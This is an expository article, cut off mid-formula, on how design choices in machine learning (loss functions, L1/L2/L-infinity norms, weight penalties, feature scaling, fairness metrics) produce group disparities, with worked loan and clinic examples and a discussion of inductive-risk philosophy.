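# How norms, loss functions and exclusion lists affect fairness in machine learning

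## Design choices, group disparities and value judgements

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers collect records of past cases and choose a type of model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. They then run a training procedure that changes the weights until the model's outputs fit the records. Banks use such models to score loan applicants, and the language models behind chatbots are trained with the same basic procedure on a far larger scale. Research on fairness in machine learning studies how the errors and benefits of these systems differ between groups of people, such as women and men or speakers of different dialects.

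Much of this research concerns the data, but developers also make many design choices that the data do not determine. They pick a loss function, the formula that turns a model's errors into the single number that training minimises. They may add a weight penalty, which discourages large weights. Developers of language models often keep an exclusion list of words or topics, and drop texts or refuse requests that contain them. Someone also chooses the metric used to measure success. Any of these choices can produce a group disparity, meaning a difference between groups in error, selection or representation.

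### One loan model, from problem to use

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, follow an imaginary loan-approval system from data collection to deployment. The team first decides whether the model should cover everyone in the state, people who have applied for loans before, or people with credit cards. It then decides what to record about them (debt history, income, occupation, number of cards) and which label, or outcome, the model should predict. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the team uses a proxy, such as whether a person repaid an earlier loan. This proxy is unavailable for people who have never received a loan.

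Next, the team prepares the data by filling in missing credit histories, grouping detailed specialities as "physician", rescaling income to run from 0 to 1, and splitting 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for a final test. The team also chooses a type of model and an objective.

Once people have chosen the records, the objective and the training procedure, these determine the model's weights, apart from some randomness in how training starts. People then choose the metric for the final test. Suresh and Guttag point out that applicants may worry about false negatives (refusals of people who would have repaid), while lenders worry more about false positives (loans to people who will not). People also set the threshold score for approving a loan, design the screen that the loan officer sees and decide whether a refused applicant can appeal.

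The data constrain these design choices, since a model trained with a badly chosen loss function will usually score poorly on the 100 comparison records. But that score is an average under a metric that the team also chose.

### What training minimises

The objective for most models of this kind has two parts:

$$J(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(h_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,R(w)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training records, $x_i$ holds the features of applicant $i$, and $y_i$ is the label, 1 for repaid and 0 for not. The model with weights $w$ gives the prediction $h_w(x_i)$, and the loss $L$ measures how bad that prediction was. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) uses the textbook term for the averaged sum, the empirical risk. Ordinary training minimises this average and has no fairness term, so we can call it average-loss training.

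A common loss for yes-or-no outcomes is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If an applicant repaid, the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave repayment a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Cross-entropy penalizes misplaced confidence equally in either direction, which amounts to treating a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious. A lender who disagrees can give one kind of error more weight. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) adds that when errors harm people, the loss may also need to depend on the person's features, because the same mistake can hurt one applicant more than another.

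The other term is the weight penalty. $R(w)$ measures the size of the weights with a norm, a rule for combining many numbers into one. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values, while the usual L2 penalty adds up their squares. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers add the penalty because a model that is free to use large weights will fit chance patterns in the training records. But the penalty can work against small groups, because a pattern that holds for a few applicants lowers the average loss only a little, and the penalty for the weight that captures it can easily be larger than that reduction.

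### Measuring a disparity

Suppose, with invented figures, that a trained model decides on 1,000 applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and that we could know who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 684 of 720 (95%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Approvals among those who would default | 36 of 180 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
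| All approvals | 720 (80%) | 40 (40%) |
| Wrong decisions | 72 (8%) | 20 (20%) |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. Here the rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 points. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates (approvals among those who would repay) and equal false positive rates (approvals among those who would default). Here the gaps are 25 and 10 points, and the equalized odds difference is the larger of the two, 0.25 on a scale from 0 (parity) to 1 (the widest possible gap). The model is correct for 92% of group A and 80% of group B, an accuracy gap of 12 points. Worst-group error is the highest error rate of any group, here 20%.

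These measures can conflict, so choosing a fairness measure is also a design choice. A model that never made a mistake would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B, because those are the shares who would repay. Its equalized odds difference would be zero, but its demographic parity gap would be 30 points. To close that gap, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or approve some who would not.

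The table also shows how a setting can act silently, meaning that it changes a group's result while barely moving the average score. The term doesn't imply secrecy or intent. The overall error is 92 in 1,000, or 9.2%, and group A accounts for nine tenths of the 1,000 cases. If the developers change one setting so that the model makes ten fewer mistakes on group A and ten more on group B, group B's error rises from 20% to 30% while the overall error stays at 9.2%.

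Breaking the score down by group would expose the change, provided that the team knows who belongs to which group and has enough test cases. Even a final test of 300 records may be too small. Only about 30 would come from group B, so the increase in its error rate from 20% to 30% would appear as nine mistakes instead of six. Few developers would draw a firm conclusion from that difference.

### Is bias only a problem of data?

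In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a blurred photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a Duke University program that turns low-resolution faces into sharp ones, and it produced the face of a white man. The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room* reported that others got similar results with Kamala Harris and Lucy Liu. In a tweet reproduced by The Gradient, Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on pictures from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, objected to this focus on data. According to VentureBeat, LeCun later explained that his claim was about PULSE and that data are not the only cause of bias. The disagreement was therefore narrower than it first appeared, but people kept repeating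 the slogan "bias is a data problem" after his clarification.

There are good reasons to attribute bias to the data. LeCun's thought experiment holds the system fixed and changes only the data, which is how one ought to test a cause. The average-loss formula has no term for group membership, so swapping the records of groups A and B would also swap which group is disadvantaged. Whatever favours one group must therefore come from the records. More data also clearly helps in some cases. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose heart-attack model misses too many cases in women; she adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. They also cite the image collection ImageNet, which takes about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do worse on some pictures from India and Pakistan. Data bias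 is also comparatively easy to find. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) quoted the economist Sendhil Mullainathan's view that people can discover and fix discrimination by an algorithm more readily than other kinds.

However, the exchange argument shows only which group will lose, not how much. Even when the results of two training set-ups don't depend on what the groups are called, the same imbalance in the records can lead to a small gap under one and a large gap under the other.

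In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that a trained model can amplify a bias in its data and that some designs amplify it more than others. Resampling or reweighting the records works only if developers know in advance which sensitive features are causing the disparity and have complete labels for those features and every proxy. Teams rarely have either the knowledge or the labels. If a design choice affects the size of the disparity, developers can also reduce it by changing the design, which may be easier. Hooker's examples include the length of training and differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any single record. Both can affect accuracy for groups with few examples.

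Some of the evidence for this comes from experiments on pruning, which removes a large share of a model's weights to reduce its size and the computation it needs. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels per face. They kept the data the same and varied the amount of pruning. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), pruning raised errors on underrepresented subgroups. In related work, quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, had a much smaller effect on individual classes. The two methods therefore differ in which groups they harm, even though engineers use them for the same reasons.

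Later results are less uniform. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports bias amplification scores for CelebA attributes at different levels of pruning. In one set of results, removing 99.5% of the weights raised the score for "big nose" from 1.9 to 8.6 and for "bags under eyes" from 1.4 to 6.3, but lowered it for "big lips" from 2.6 to 2.1 and for "blond hair" from 1.0 to 0.4. The score measures something different from subgroup error, so these results don't directly contradict the earlier work, but they do mean that "pruning increases bias" is too strong as a general rule.

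Hooker's argument needs only one case in which the disparity changes while the data stay fixed, because that is enough to refute the view that bias is only in the data. Such a case does not show that design matters more than data, and the pruning results suggest that the two are closely linked, since the groups that suffer tend to be those with few examples. Some of what people call data problems are also the result of human choices. Suresh and Guttag describe a colleague who predicts the suitability of job candidates from past human ratings. He collects many more CVs from women, but nothing changes because the ratings themselves were skewed. Extra information can even make things worse when the label is a poor proxy for the real target, as Stanford HAI reports of research on risk scores by Nyarko and two colleagues. Synced (2020) quoted a critic of LeCun who argued that biased benchmarks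 affect the systems themselves. Researchers keep the designs that score well, so if the test data are skewed, they will keep designs that suit the skewed data.

### How a setting can carry a value judgement

The best case for calling the choice of a loss function a value judgement comes from an older debate about scientists. Philosophers use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

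*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the classic argument for the claim in its title. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The thresholds differ because we judge that deaths matter more than faulty buckles, which is an ethical judgement.

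Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to steps that come well before anyone accepts a hypothesis. The example is research on whether dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A stricter standard of statistical significance gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. Reducing both at once requires more animals, and a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million. False positives lead to needless regulation and false negatives leave the public exposed, so whoever sets the standard is trading one harm against the other. Judging borderline slides involves the same trade-off, because a pathologist who calls them all benign makes dioxin look safer. Pathologists examined the same rat-liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours, and in the last round seven experts settled disputed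 slides by majority vote.

Douglas gives values an indirect role. Where the evidence leaves a choice open, researchers can use values to weigh the consequences of error, but not as evidence that a hypothesis is true.

In machine learning, someone who weights bad loans more heavily than wrongful refusals is trading one kind of error against another, as the toxicologist does when picking a significance level. Someone who writes an exclusion list makes a similar trade, since a longer list removes more harmful pages but also more harmless ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the same point about test scores, using a public challenge to predict how people's lives turn out, in which the models did poorly. Wrongly concluding that life outcomes are hard to predict could deprive people of useful policies, while the opposite mistake could lead to bad algorithms being used to make decisions.

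The main reply to Rudner goes back to Jeffrey (1956), who denied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a test suggests that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child, so no single verdict can serve both. Jeffrey argued that the scientist should instead report a probability and let each of them decide.

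For loans this works well up to a point. If a repaid loan earns the lender $g$ and a default costs $l$, the lender should approve an applicant with repayment probability $p$ whenever $pg > (1-p)l$, or equivalently $p > l/(g+l)$. A bank for which a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns will approve applicants whose repayment probability is above 0.75, while a public lender that gives the two equal weight will approve those above 0.5. Both can use the same model, and its developer doesn't have to decide how to weigh defaults against repaid loans.

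The weight penalty can affect lending decisions by changing the probability $p$ that the model gives. In the earlier example, 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay. If length of credit history is the only feature that distinguishes the groups, a model with a light penalty gives probabilities of about 0.80 for applicants from group A and 0.50 for those from group B. With a penalty heavy enough to push the weight on that feature to zero, it gives 0.77 for everybody. The bank then approves everyone under the heavy penalty and nobody from group B under the light one. Neither result is exactly a mistake, because 0.77 is the right figure for an applicant about whom nothing else is known. But the bank cannot recover 0.80 and 0.50 from 0.77, so the person who set $\lambda$ made part of the lending decision before the model gave any probabilities.

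The developer can often settle $\lambda$ by taking whichever value predicts best on fresh records, so a defender of Jeffrey could call the choice a technical matter. But "best" here means best on average, and two values of $\lambda$ can tie on average while group B's results differ a great deal. The light penalty isn't obviously fairer, either. About 60 of the 600 training records would come from group B, so the figure of 50% could easily be off by six or seven points. The developer has to weigh the risk of missing a real difference against the risk of treating noise as one, and the evidence doesn't determine how much weight each risk should get.

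Both sides of the 1950s debate partly saw this difficulty. Rudner argued that to report a probability of $p$ is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is $p$. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but counted the objection among the weightiest against the proposal. He conceded more in a footnote, where he noted that Rudolf Carnap's theory of confirmation requires someone to first choose the function that turns evidence into probabilities, which Carnap called a practical decision. A training objective is such a function. Douglas's answer to Jeffrey fits the case even better. Douglas argued that scientists take some risks of error so early that the people who use their results never hear of them and so cannot weigh them.

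Philosophers still disagree about this. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes the verdict that the debate over values in science "has largely come to a close" in favour of admitting them. MacGillivray (2019), however, wants to keep values out of risk assessment and handle them in an explicit analysis of the decision. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that formal methods cannot resolve some of the trade-offs in enquiry. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's original argument and rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. When a loss function is fixed before training, Jeffrey's division of labour seems to work for the final threshold but not for the settings that shape the probabilities. A developer could partly repair it by training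 under several settings and showing users the results for each group. That would be in the spirit of Jeffrey, who allowed that a scientist might make a separate decision for each use.

*Where Is the Normative Proof* (Cooper, 2020) argues that fairness researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully, because a theorem about convex functions may not hold for other functions, but leave their moral assumptions unstated. Much of the literature describes a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, as if accuracy were free of values. Cooper examines a proof that collecting more features about a disadvantaged group can improve fairness without reducing accuracy. The proof is sound, but collecting those features increases surveillance of people who are already watched more than others, and the objective doesn't account for that burden. Another paper chooses fairness measures by asking members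 of the public which ones seem fair. This assumes that people judge fairness well and agree about it, and the American dispute over affirmative action suggests otherwise. Cooper recommends that researchers state their moral assumptions and test whether their conclusions hold when those assumptions change, as they already do with mathematical ones. The argument is based on a close reading of a few selected papers, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

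### Unequal effects, purposes and justifications

People who argue about design choices often confuse the claims that a choice has unequal effects, that someone made it to promote a value, and that it needs a moral justification. Each claim can be true without the others, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Researchers can measure whether a design choice affects groups unequally by training the model twice on the same data with different settings and comparing the results by group. The designers' intentions do not affect the result.

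Purpose depends on what the developers had in mind, and a disparity is weak evidence of that because many settings come from habit. Douglas notes that researchers mostly take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from their statistics software, and a developer who leaves $\lambda$ at the default has probably not weighed the consequences. *Five views on the foundations of data science* presents the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane as holding that no choice is neutral, and that ignoring bias, trying to remove it and modelling whatever patterns the data contain all reflect values. That is right in the sense that each option has consequences somebody could weigh, but it does not show that anybody weighed them.

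A measured gap between groups does not by itself settle whether a choice needs a moral justification, which is an ethical question. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, reserves the word discrimination for treatment that systematically disadvantages one social group relative to others. If one employer rejected left-handed applicants, that would be arbitrary, but it would become especially concerning if left-handed people met the same barrier everywhere. The chapter also separates deliberate discrimination through proxies, such as using first names to infer gender, from rules that produce a disparity unintentionally. For unintentional disparities, the test is whether the rule serves the decision maker's goal. An employer who needs accountants may have a good reason to require a credential that one group holds more often, although critics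 can still object that the difference in credentials stems from an earlier injustice.

The heavy penalty in the loan example shows that these questions can have very different answers. It has a large effect on group B, whose members all get loans, whereas none did under the light penalty. The developer may have chosen it only to keep the model from fitting noise. Whether group B has gained is open to dispute, since half of its members will repay their loans and the other half will default on debts they would not otherwise have had.

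## Mathematical results: how the choice of norm divides error between groups

In the loan example, a heavy weight penalty gave every applicant the same repayment probability, while a light one gave the two groups different probabilities. In simple cases we can work out such effects exactly, but the answer depends on what the norm measures. A loss function can apply a norm to a model's errors on individual people, while a weight penalty applies one to the model's weights. To compare whole models, we can also apply a norm to the losses of different groups, which gives a single score that economists would call a social objective. L1, L2 and L-infinity are used in all three ways but favour different people in each, so the claim that L2 is fairer than L1 means little unless we know what the norm is applied to.

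For numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any $p\ge 1$, the general formula is

$$\lVert x\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p=1$ gives L1 and $p=2$ gives L2. As $p$ grows, the term with the largest absolute value dominates the sum, and the norm approaches that value, which is the L-infinity norm.

### One number for two groups

Suppose a clinic must set one appointment length for 100 patients. Seventy belong to the majority and need 10 minutes, while thirty belong to a minority and need 20. A minute too long counts as much as a minute too short.

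Under L1, the clinic minimises the total absolute error. Lengthening the appointment from 10 to 11 minutes adds a minute of error for each of 70 people and removes a minute for each of 30, so the total rises by 40 minutes. The best length is therefore 10, the median. Under L2, the clinic minimises $70(c-10)^2+30(20-c)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $70(c-10)=30(20-c)$, so $c=13$, the mean. Under L-infinity, the clinic minimises the largest error, so the best length is 15, the midpoint.

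| Norm applied to errors | Length chosen | Error for each majority patient | Error for each minority patient | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 300 |
| L2 | 13 | 3 | 7 | 420 |
| L-infinity | 15 | 5 | 5 | 500 |

More generally, let the minority's share be $q$ (below one half) and the gap between the two groups' needs be $d$. L1 gives each minority member an error of $d$, L2 gives $(1-q)d$ and L-infinity gives $d/2$. For $p$ above 1, the ratio of the majority's error to the minority's is $(q/(1-q))^{1/(p-1)}$. In the clinic, the majority's error is about 4.0 minutes and the minority's about 6.0 at $p=3$, and they are about 4.3 and 5.7 at $p=4$.

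The median does not depend on how far the minority's values are from the majority's. If the thirty patients needed 60 minutes instead of 20, the L1 solution would still be 10, but the mean would rise to 25. The L1 solution can also change abruptly when the groups are close in size. If the group that needs 20 minutes grew from 49 patients out of 100 to 51, the L1 solution would jump from 10 to 20, while the mean would move from 14.9 to 15.1.

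Squared error gives extra influence to people whose needs are far from everyone else's. In the first example those people were the minority, but they can also belong to the majority. Suppose that 60 majority patients need 10 minutes, another 10 majority patients need 50, and the 30 minority patients need 12. The median is 10, which leaves the minority with an error of 2 minutes. The ten patients who need 50 minutes raise the mean to 14.6, which leaves the minority with an error of 2.6. L-infinity chooses 30, halfway between the extremes, and the minority's error is 18.

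Statisticians often use absolute error because it limits the influence of extreme values. If the ten records of 50 minutes were typing mistakes, the median would be the better choice for both groups, but if they describe ten people with a serious illness, the median is badly wrong for all ten. The numbers are the same in both cases, so someone has to find out what the records mean before choosing the loss.

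When patients report their own needs, another argument for the median is that none of them can gain by exaggerating. Under the mean, the thirty minority patients in the first example could each claim to need 43 minutes and 20 seconds, and the clinic would then set the 20 minutes they want. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* studies the same problem with a facility on a line, where each person wants it as close as possible. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their location. When the planner wants to minimise the $L_p$ norm of people's distances to the facility, the median gives a norm at most $2^{1-1/p}$ times the smallest possible, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. The factor is 1 at $p=1$, about 1.41 at $p=2$, and 2 for L-infinity. The clinic example reaches the L-infinity bound, since the largest error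 is 10 minutes under the median and 5 under the midpoint.

### Which statistic a loss targets

The clinic has only two kinds of patient, but the same reasoning applies to any distribution of outcomes. Finocchiaro (2024), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, uses a branch of statistics that studies which feature of a distribution a loss function picks out. A property is a rule that assigns a summary, such as the mean, to each distribution. A loss $L$ elicits the property $\Gamma$ if, for every distribution $P$ of the outcome $Y$,

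$$\Gamma(P)=\arg\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}\,[L(t,Y)]$$

The mean minimizes expected squared loss, because the derivative of $\mathbb{E}[(t-Y)^2]$ is $2(t-\mathbb{E}[Y])$, which is zero only when $t$ is the mean. The median minimizes expected absolute loss, because the slope is the probability that $Y$ lies below $t$ minus the probability that it lies above, and these are equal at the median. The 0-1 loss is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its expected value is the probability that $Y$ differs from $t$, so the best answer is the mode, the most common outcome.

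This difference can decide who gets a loan. Suppose 45% of people in a group would repay, and the model knows nothing else about them. A model trained with squared loss or cross-entropy gives each person a repayment probability of 0.45, so a lender whose threshold is 0.4 can approve them. With 0-1 loss, the best prediction is "default" for everyone, and the lender can't see that 45% would repay. Absolute loss gives the same prediction here, because the median of a yes-or-no outcome is its more common value.

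The choice of loss can matter even when a model makes separate predictions for each group. Suppose nine members of a group of ten need £10 of care and one needs £110. Predicting the mean, £20, minimises squared loss, and predicting the median, £10, minimises absolute loss. If a health service multiplies the prediction by ten to set the group's budget, squared loss gives £200, which is what the group needs, and absolute loss gives £100. A group whose needs are distributed roughly symmetrically would get about the same budget either way. Basing budgets on the median therefore underfunds groups with a few very costly members, although in this example the median is the more accurate prediction for nine of the ten people.

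Finocchiaro studies how adding a fairness penalty to the loss affects which decisions are best. The main theorem shows that, for problems with a finite set of possible decisions and under some technical conditions, the penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged for every distribution only if minimizing the penalty alone would lead to the same decisions as minimizing the loss, or if the penalty has no effect. A penalty on the demographic parity gap meets neither condition, because any policy that approves both groups at the same rate minimizes it, whatever the applicants' chances of repaying.

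In an example with two applicants from different groups, the lender minimizes an objective that gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the average chance of a wrong decision and weight $\lambda$ to the difference between the two decisions. With no penalty ($\lambda=0$), the lender approves anyone whose repayment probability is above 0.5. At $\lambda=0.1$, the decisions differ only if one probability is above about 0.61 and the other is below about 0.39. Otherwise both applicants are approved if their probabilities add up to more than 1, and both are refused if they add up to less. So applicants at 0.8 and 0.45 both get loans, which helps the second, but applicants at 0.55 and 0.2 are both refused, which hurts the first without helping the second. Once $\lambda$ reaches one third, the lender always makes the same decision for both.

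Some penalties pass the test. Finocchiaro's examples are bounded group loss, which limits each group's average loss, and multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match the observed rates within many groups. These penalties do not change what an unrestricted model should predict. They can still help in practice, because real models are too limited to make the best prediction for everyone, and the penalty affects who gets the worse predictions.

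### How a penalty shrinks a group's correction

Suppose the clinic's model is also given each patient's group. It can then set a base length for everyone and add a correction $w$ for the minority. The correct value of $w$ is 10 minutes. Without a weight penalty, training gives $w=10$ and the error is zero for every patient, whichever norm the loss uses. The groups conflicted in the first example only because the model had to use one length for both, and a weight penalty can bring that conflict back.

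Let the group's share of the population be $q$, and leave the base length (the intercept) free of any penalty. For a given $w$, the best base length under squared error leaves each group member short by $(1-q)(10-w)$ and gives everyone else $q(10-w)$ too much. Averaging the squares of these errors over the population and halving the result gives

$$\tfrac12\,q(1-q)(10-w)^2$$

The factor $q(1-q)$ is the variance of the group feature, which is 1 for members and 0 for others. It is 0.25 for a group that makes up half the population but only 0.0099 for a group that makes up 1%. A missing correction for the 1% group therefore adds about 1/25 as much to the average loss as the same missing correction for the larger group.

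Write $v$ for $q(1-q)$. With an L2 penalty of $\tfrac{k}{2}w^2$, setting the derivative to zero gives $v(10-w)=kw$. With an L1 penalty of $k|w|$, the balance is $v(10-w)=k$, unless the penalty is so strong that $w$ stays at zero. The solutions are

$$w_{L2}=\frac{10\,v}{v+k},\qquad w_{L1}=\max\!\Big(0,\ 10-\frac{k}{v}\Big)$$

In both cases small groups lose more of their correction.

Developers often standardise features before training, however. They subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which for a group feature is $s=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Training then works with the rescaled weight $u=sw$, and the penalty applies to $u$. The loss becomes $\tfrac12(10s-u)^2$. Minimising it with each penalty and dividing by $s$ to return to minutes gives

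$$w_{L2}=\frac{10}{1+k},\qquad w_{L1}=\max\!\Big(0,\ 10-\frac{k}{s}\Big)$$

The group's share has dropped out of the L2 formula but not out of the L1 formula.

| Group's share | L2, standardised, $k=1$ | L1, standardised, $k=1$ | L2, not standardised, $k=0.1$ | L1, not standardised, $k=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 5 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

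An L2 penalty multiplies the correction by a fraction, so it never removes the correction entirely. An L1 penalty subtracts an amount that grows as the group gets smaller, so the correction disappears for groups below a certain share of the population. With the strengths in the table, that share is about 1%, with or without standardising. Above it, L1 can leave a larger correction than L2, and in the standardised case it does so for any group above about 4% of the population. These thresholds depend on $k$, and the same $k$ does not mean the same strength under both penalties, so the table does not show which penalty is generally better for a group.

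When L1 removes the correction for a group that makes up 1% of patients, each member's appointment is 9.9 minutes too short and everyone else's is 0.1 minutes too long. The average error over all patients is only 0.2 minutes. In the original clinic, where the minority makes up 30% of patients, removing the correction gives errors of 7 minutes for the minority and 3 minutes for everyone else, the same errors the model would make without group information. The standardised L2 penalty with $k=1$ halves those errors to 3.5 and 1.5 minutes.

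### Scaling as a further choice

These formulas are a special case of results in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression* (Larsson and Wallin, 2025), which found almost no earlier research on the subject. Developers usually choose a scaling method because it is standard or convenient for computation. Standardising turns the zeros in a table into other numbers, so software can no longer store a large table of mostly zeros compactly. Teams with such tables may prefer to divide each feature by its largest absolute value, which keeps the zeros. This doesn't change a group feature that contains only 0 and 1, so the columns for unstandardised data apply. Choosing this method over standardising to save memory can therefore reduce the correction for a 1% group under L2 from 5 to nearly nothing.

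An L1 penalty can also be made independent of the group's share by dividing the feature by its variance, $q(1-q)$, instead of its standard deviation. The correction is then $10-k$ for any group, or 9 at $k=1$. Larsson and Wallin prove that no such scaling removes the dependence for the elastic net, a popular method that combines L1 and L2 penalties. They solve this by giving each feature its own penalty strength, proportional to the feature's variance.

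Scaling also affects how a model treats group membership relative to other features, such as income. If the two groups are the same size and the group feature is left unscaled as 0 and 1, an L1 penalty shrinks the effect of switching groups by the same fraction as the effect of a four-standard-deviation change in income. Larsson and Wallin think two standard deviations is a more sensible default, but would prefer developers to use what they know about the data. Under an L2 penalty with all features standardised, the two effects shrink by the same fraction whatever comparison the developer has in mind.

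The calculations so far assume no noise, so they leave out the benefit of a penalty. If there are 600 records and individual needs vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, an unpenalised estimate of the correction for a 1% group (six people) has a standard error of about 4.1 minutes. The standardised L2 penalty with $k=1$ halves this to about 2.1 minutes but makes the estimate 5 minutes too low on average. The root-mean-square error is then 5.4 minutes, compared with 4.1 without the penalty, so the penalty leaves the group worse off. If individual needs vary three times as much, the root-mean-square error is 12.3 minutes without the penalty and 7.9 with it, so the group is better off with the penalty.

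Protecting small groups from shrinkage has the same drawback. Larsson and Wallin show that as a feature becomes more unbalanced, estimates with weak scaling go to zero, while those with strong scaling become increasingly variable. They suggest tuning the amount of scaling on held-out data. As with $\lambda$ in the loan example, the value that scores best on average may still be bad for a small group.

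The exact formulas assume that features are uncorrelated, which Larsson and Wallin concede almost never happens in practice. They therefore ran simulations with 500 records and 1,000 features, of which 20 were relevant. With no scaling, an L1 penalty consistently gave a weight of zero to a relevant feature that had the same value in 99% of records, whether or not the features were correlated. But if a feature marking group membership gets a zero weight and postcode closely tracks membership, the model may recover most of the correction through postcode, and the group's error may hardly rise. No comparable formula exists for neural networks, so evidence on the effect of weight decay has to come from experiments.

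### Adding up the losses of groups

Suppose a lender is choosing between three models. The first, from the earlier table, has error rates of 8% for group A and 20% for group B. The other two are invented for this example. One has rates of 13% for group A and 16% for group B, and the other has 15% for both. No model is better than another for both groups, so the lender needs a way to weigh one group's errors against the other's.

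If $h_1,\dots,h_t$ are the losses of $t$ groups, an $L_p$ social objective ranks models by $(\sum_i h_i^p)^{1/p}$. At $p=1$ this is the total loss, and the first model is best, with 28 against 29 and 30. At $p=2$ the scores are about 21.5, 20.6 and 21.2, so the second model is best. $L_\infty$ counts only the worse-off group's loss, so the third model is best, with 15. As $p$ increases from 1, the first model is best up to about $p=1.4$, the second from there until slightly above $p=8$, and the third beyond that.

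A small increase in group $i$'s loss $h_i$ raises the objective in proportion to $h_i^{p-1}$, which explains the shift. If one group's loss is twice another's, a small increase in the higher loss raises the objective by the same amount as an equal increase in the lower one at $p=1$, twice as much at $p=2$ and 16 times as much at $p=5$. As $p$ goes to infinity, the lower loss stops affecting the objective unless the two are tied.

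These scores count each group once, although group A has nine times as many applicants. If the lender weights the groups by size, $p=1$ gives the overall error rate, which is 9.2% for the first model. The first model then scores better than the second until $p$ reaches a value between 5 and 6, instead of 1.4. Knowing that a system uses $p=2$ is therefore of little use without knowing how the groups are weighted.

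The appointment length that minimizes a norm also depends on whether the norm is applied to individual errors or to group averages. In the clinic with ten majority patients who need 50 minutes, minimizing the L-infinity norm of individual errors gave 30-minute appointments, but minimizing it over the two groups' average errors gives 10-minute appointments. The majority is worse off at that length, with an average error of 5.7 minutes against the minority's 2, and no other length would reduce the majority's average.

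### Choosing p

Much of the research on this choice comes from planning problems such as where to put clinics and pharmacies. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) gives an example with one facility and three groups of clients. Minimising the total distance over all clients puts the facility near the middle of one group, whose average distance is 0.21, while a more distant group's average is 0.89. The distant group's average falls to 0.71 if the planner instead minimises the sum of the three group averages (L1), to 0.66 under L2, and to 0.54 under L-infinity. The average for all clients rises from 0.35 to 0.45 under L1 and to 0.48 under both L2 and L-infinity. Most of this increase therefore comes from counting groups equally under L1, rather than from moving to a higher norm.

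Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, say that there is no straightforward way to find the right $p$ for an application. The usual method is to solve the problem for several values and see whether any of the results looks acceptable. In *Fairly Extreme* (2023), an earlier paper on sharing out power cuts after a storm or other disaster, they describe it as an open question why values of $p$ between 1 and infinity capture fairness at all, although informal explanations exist. They measure the price of fairness as the relative increase in the total amount of power cut. If the smallest possible total is 100 megawatts and a fairer plan cuts 110, the price of fairness is 10%.

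Their alternative is to keep the total as the objective and add a constraint. For $n$ non-negative amounts $u$, the L1 norm always lies between $\lVert u\rVert_2$, when one person bears everything, and $\sqrt n\,\lVert u\rVert_2$, when all bear the same. A plan is at least $\varepsilon$-fair if

$$(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt n)\,\lVert u\rVert_2\le\lVert u\rVert_1$$

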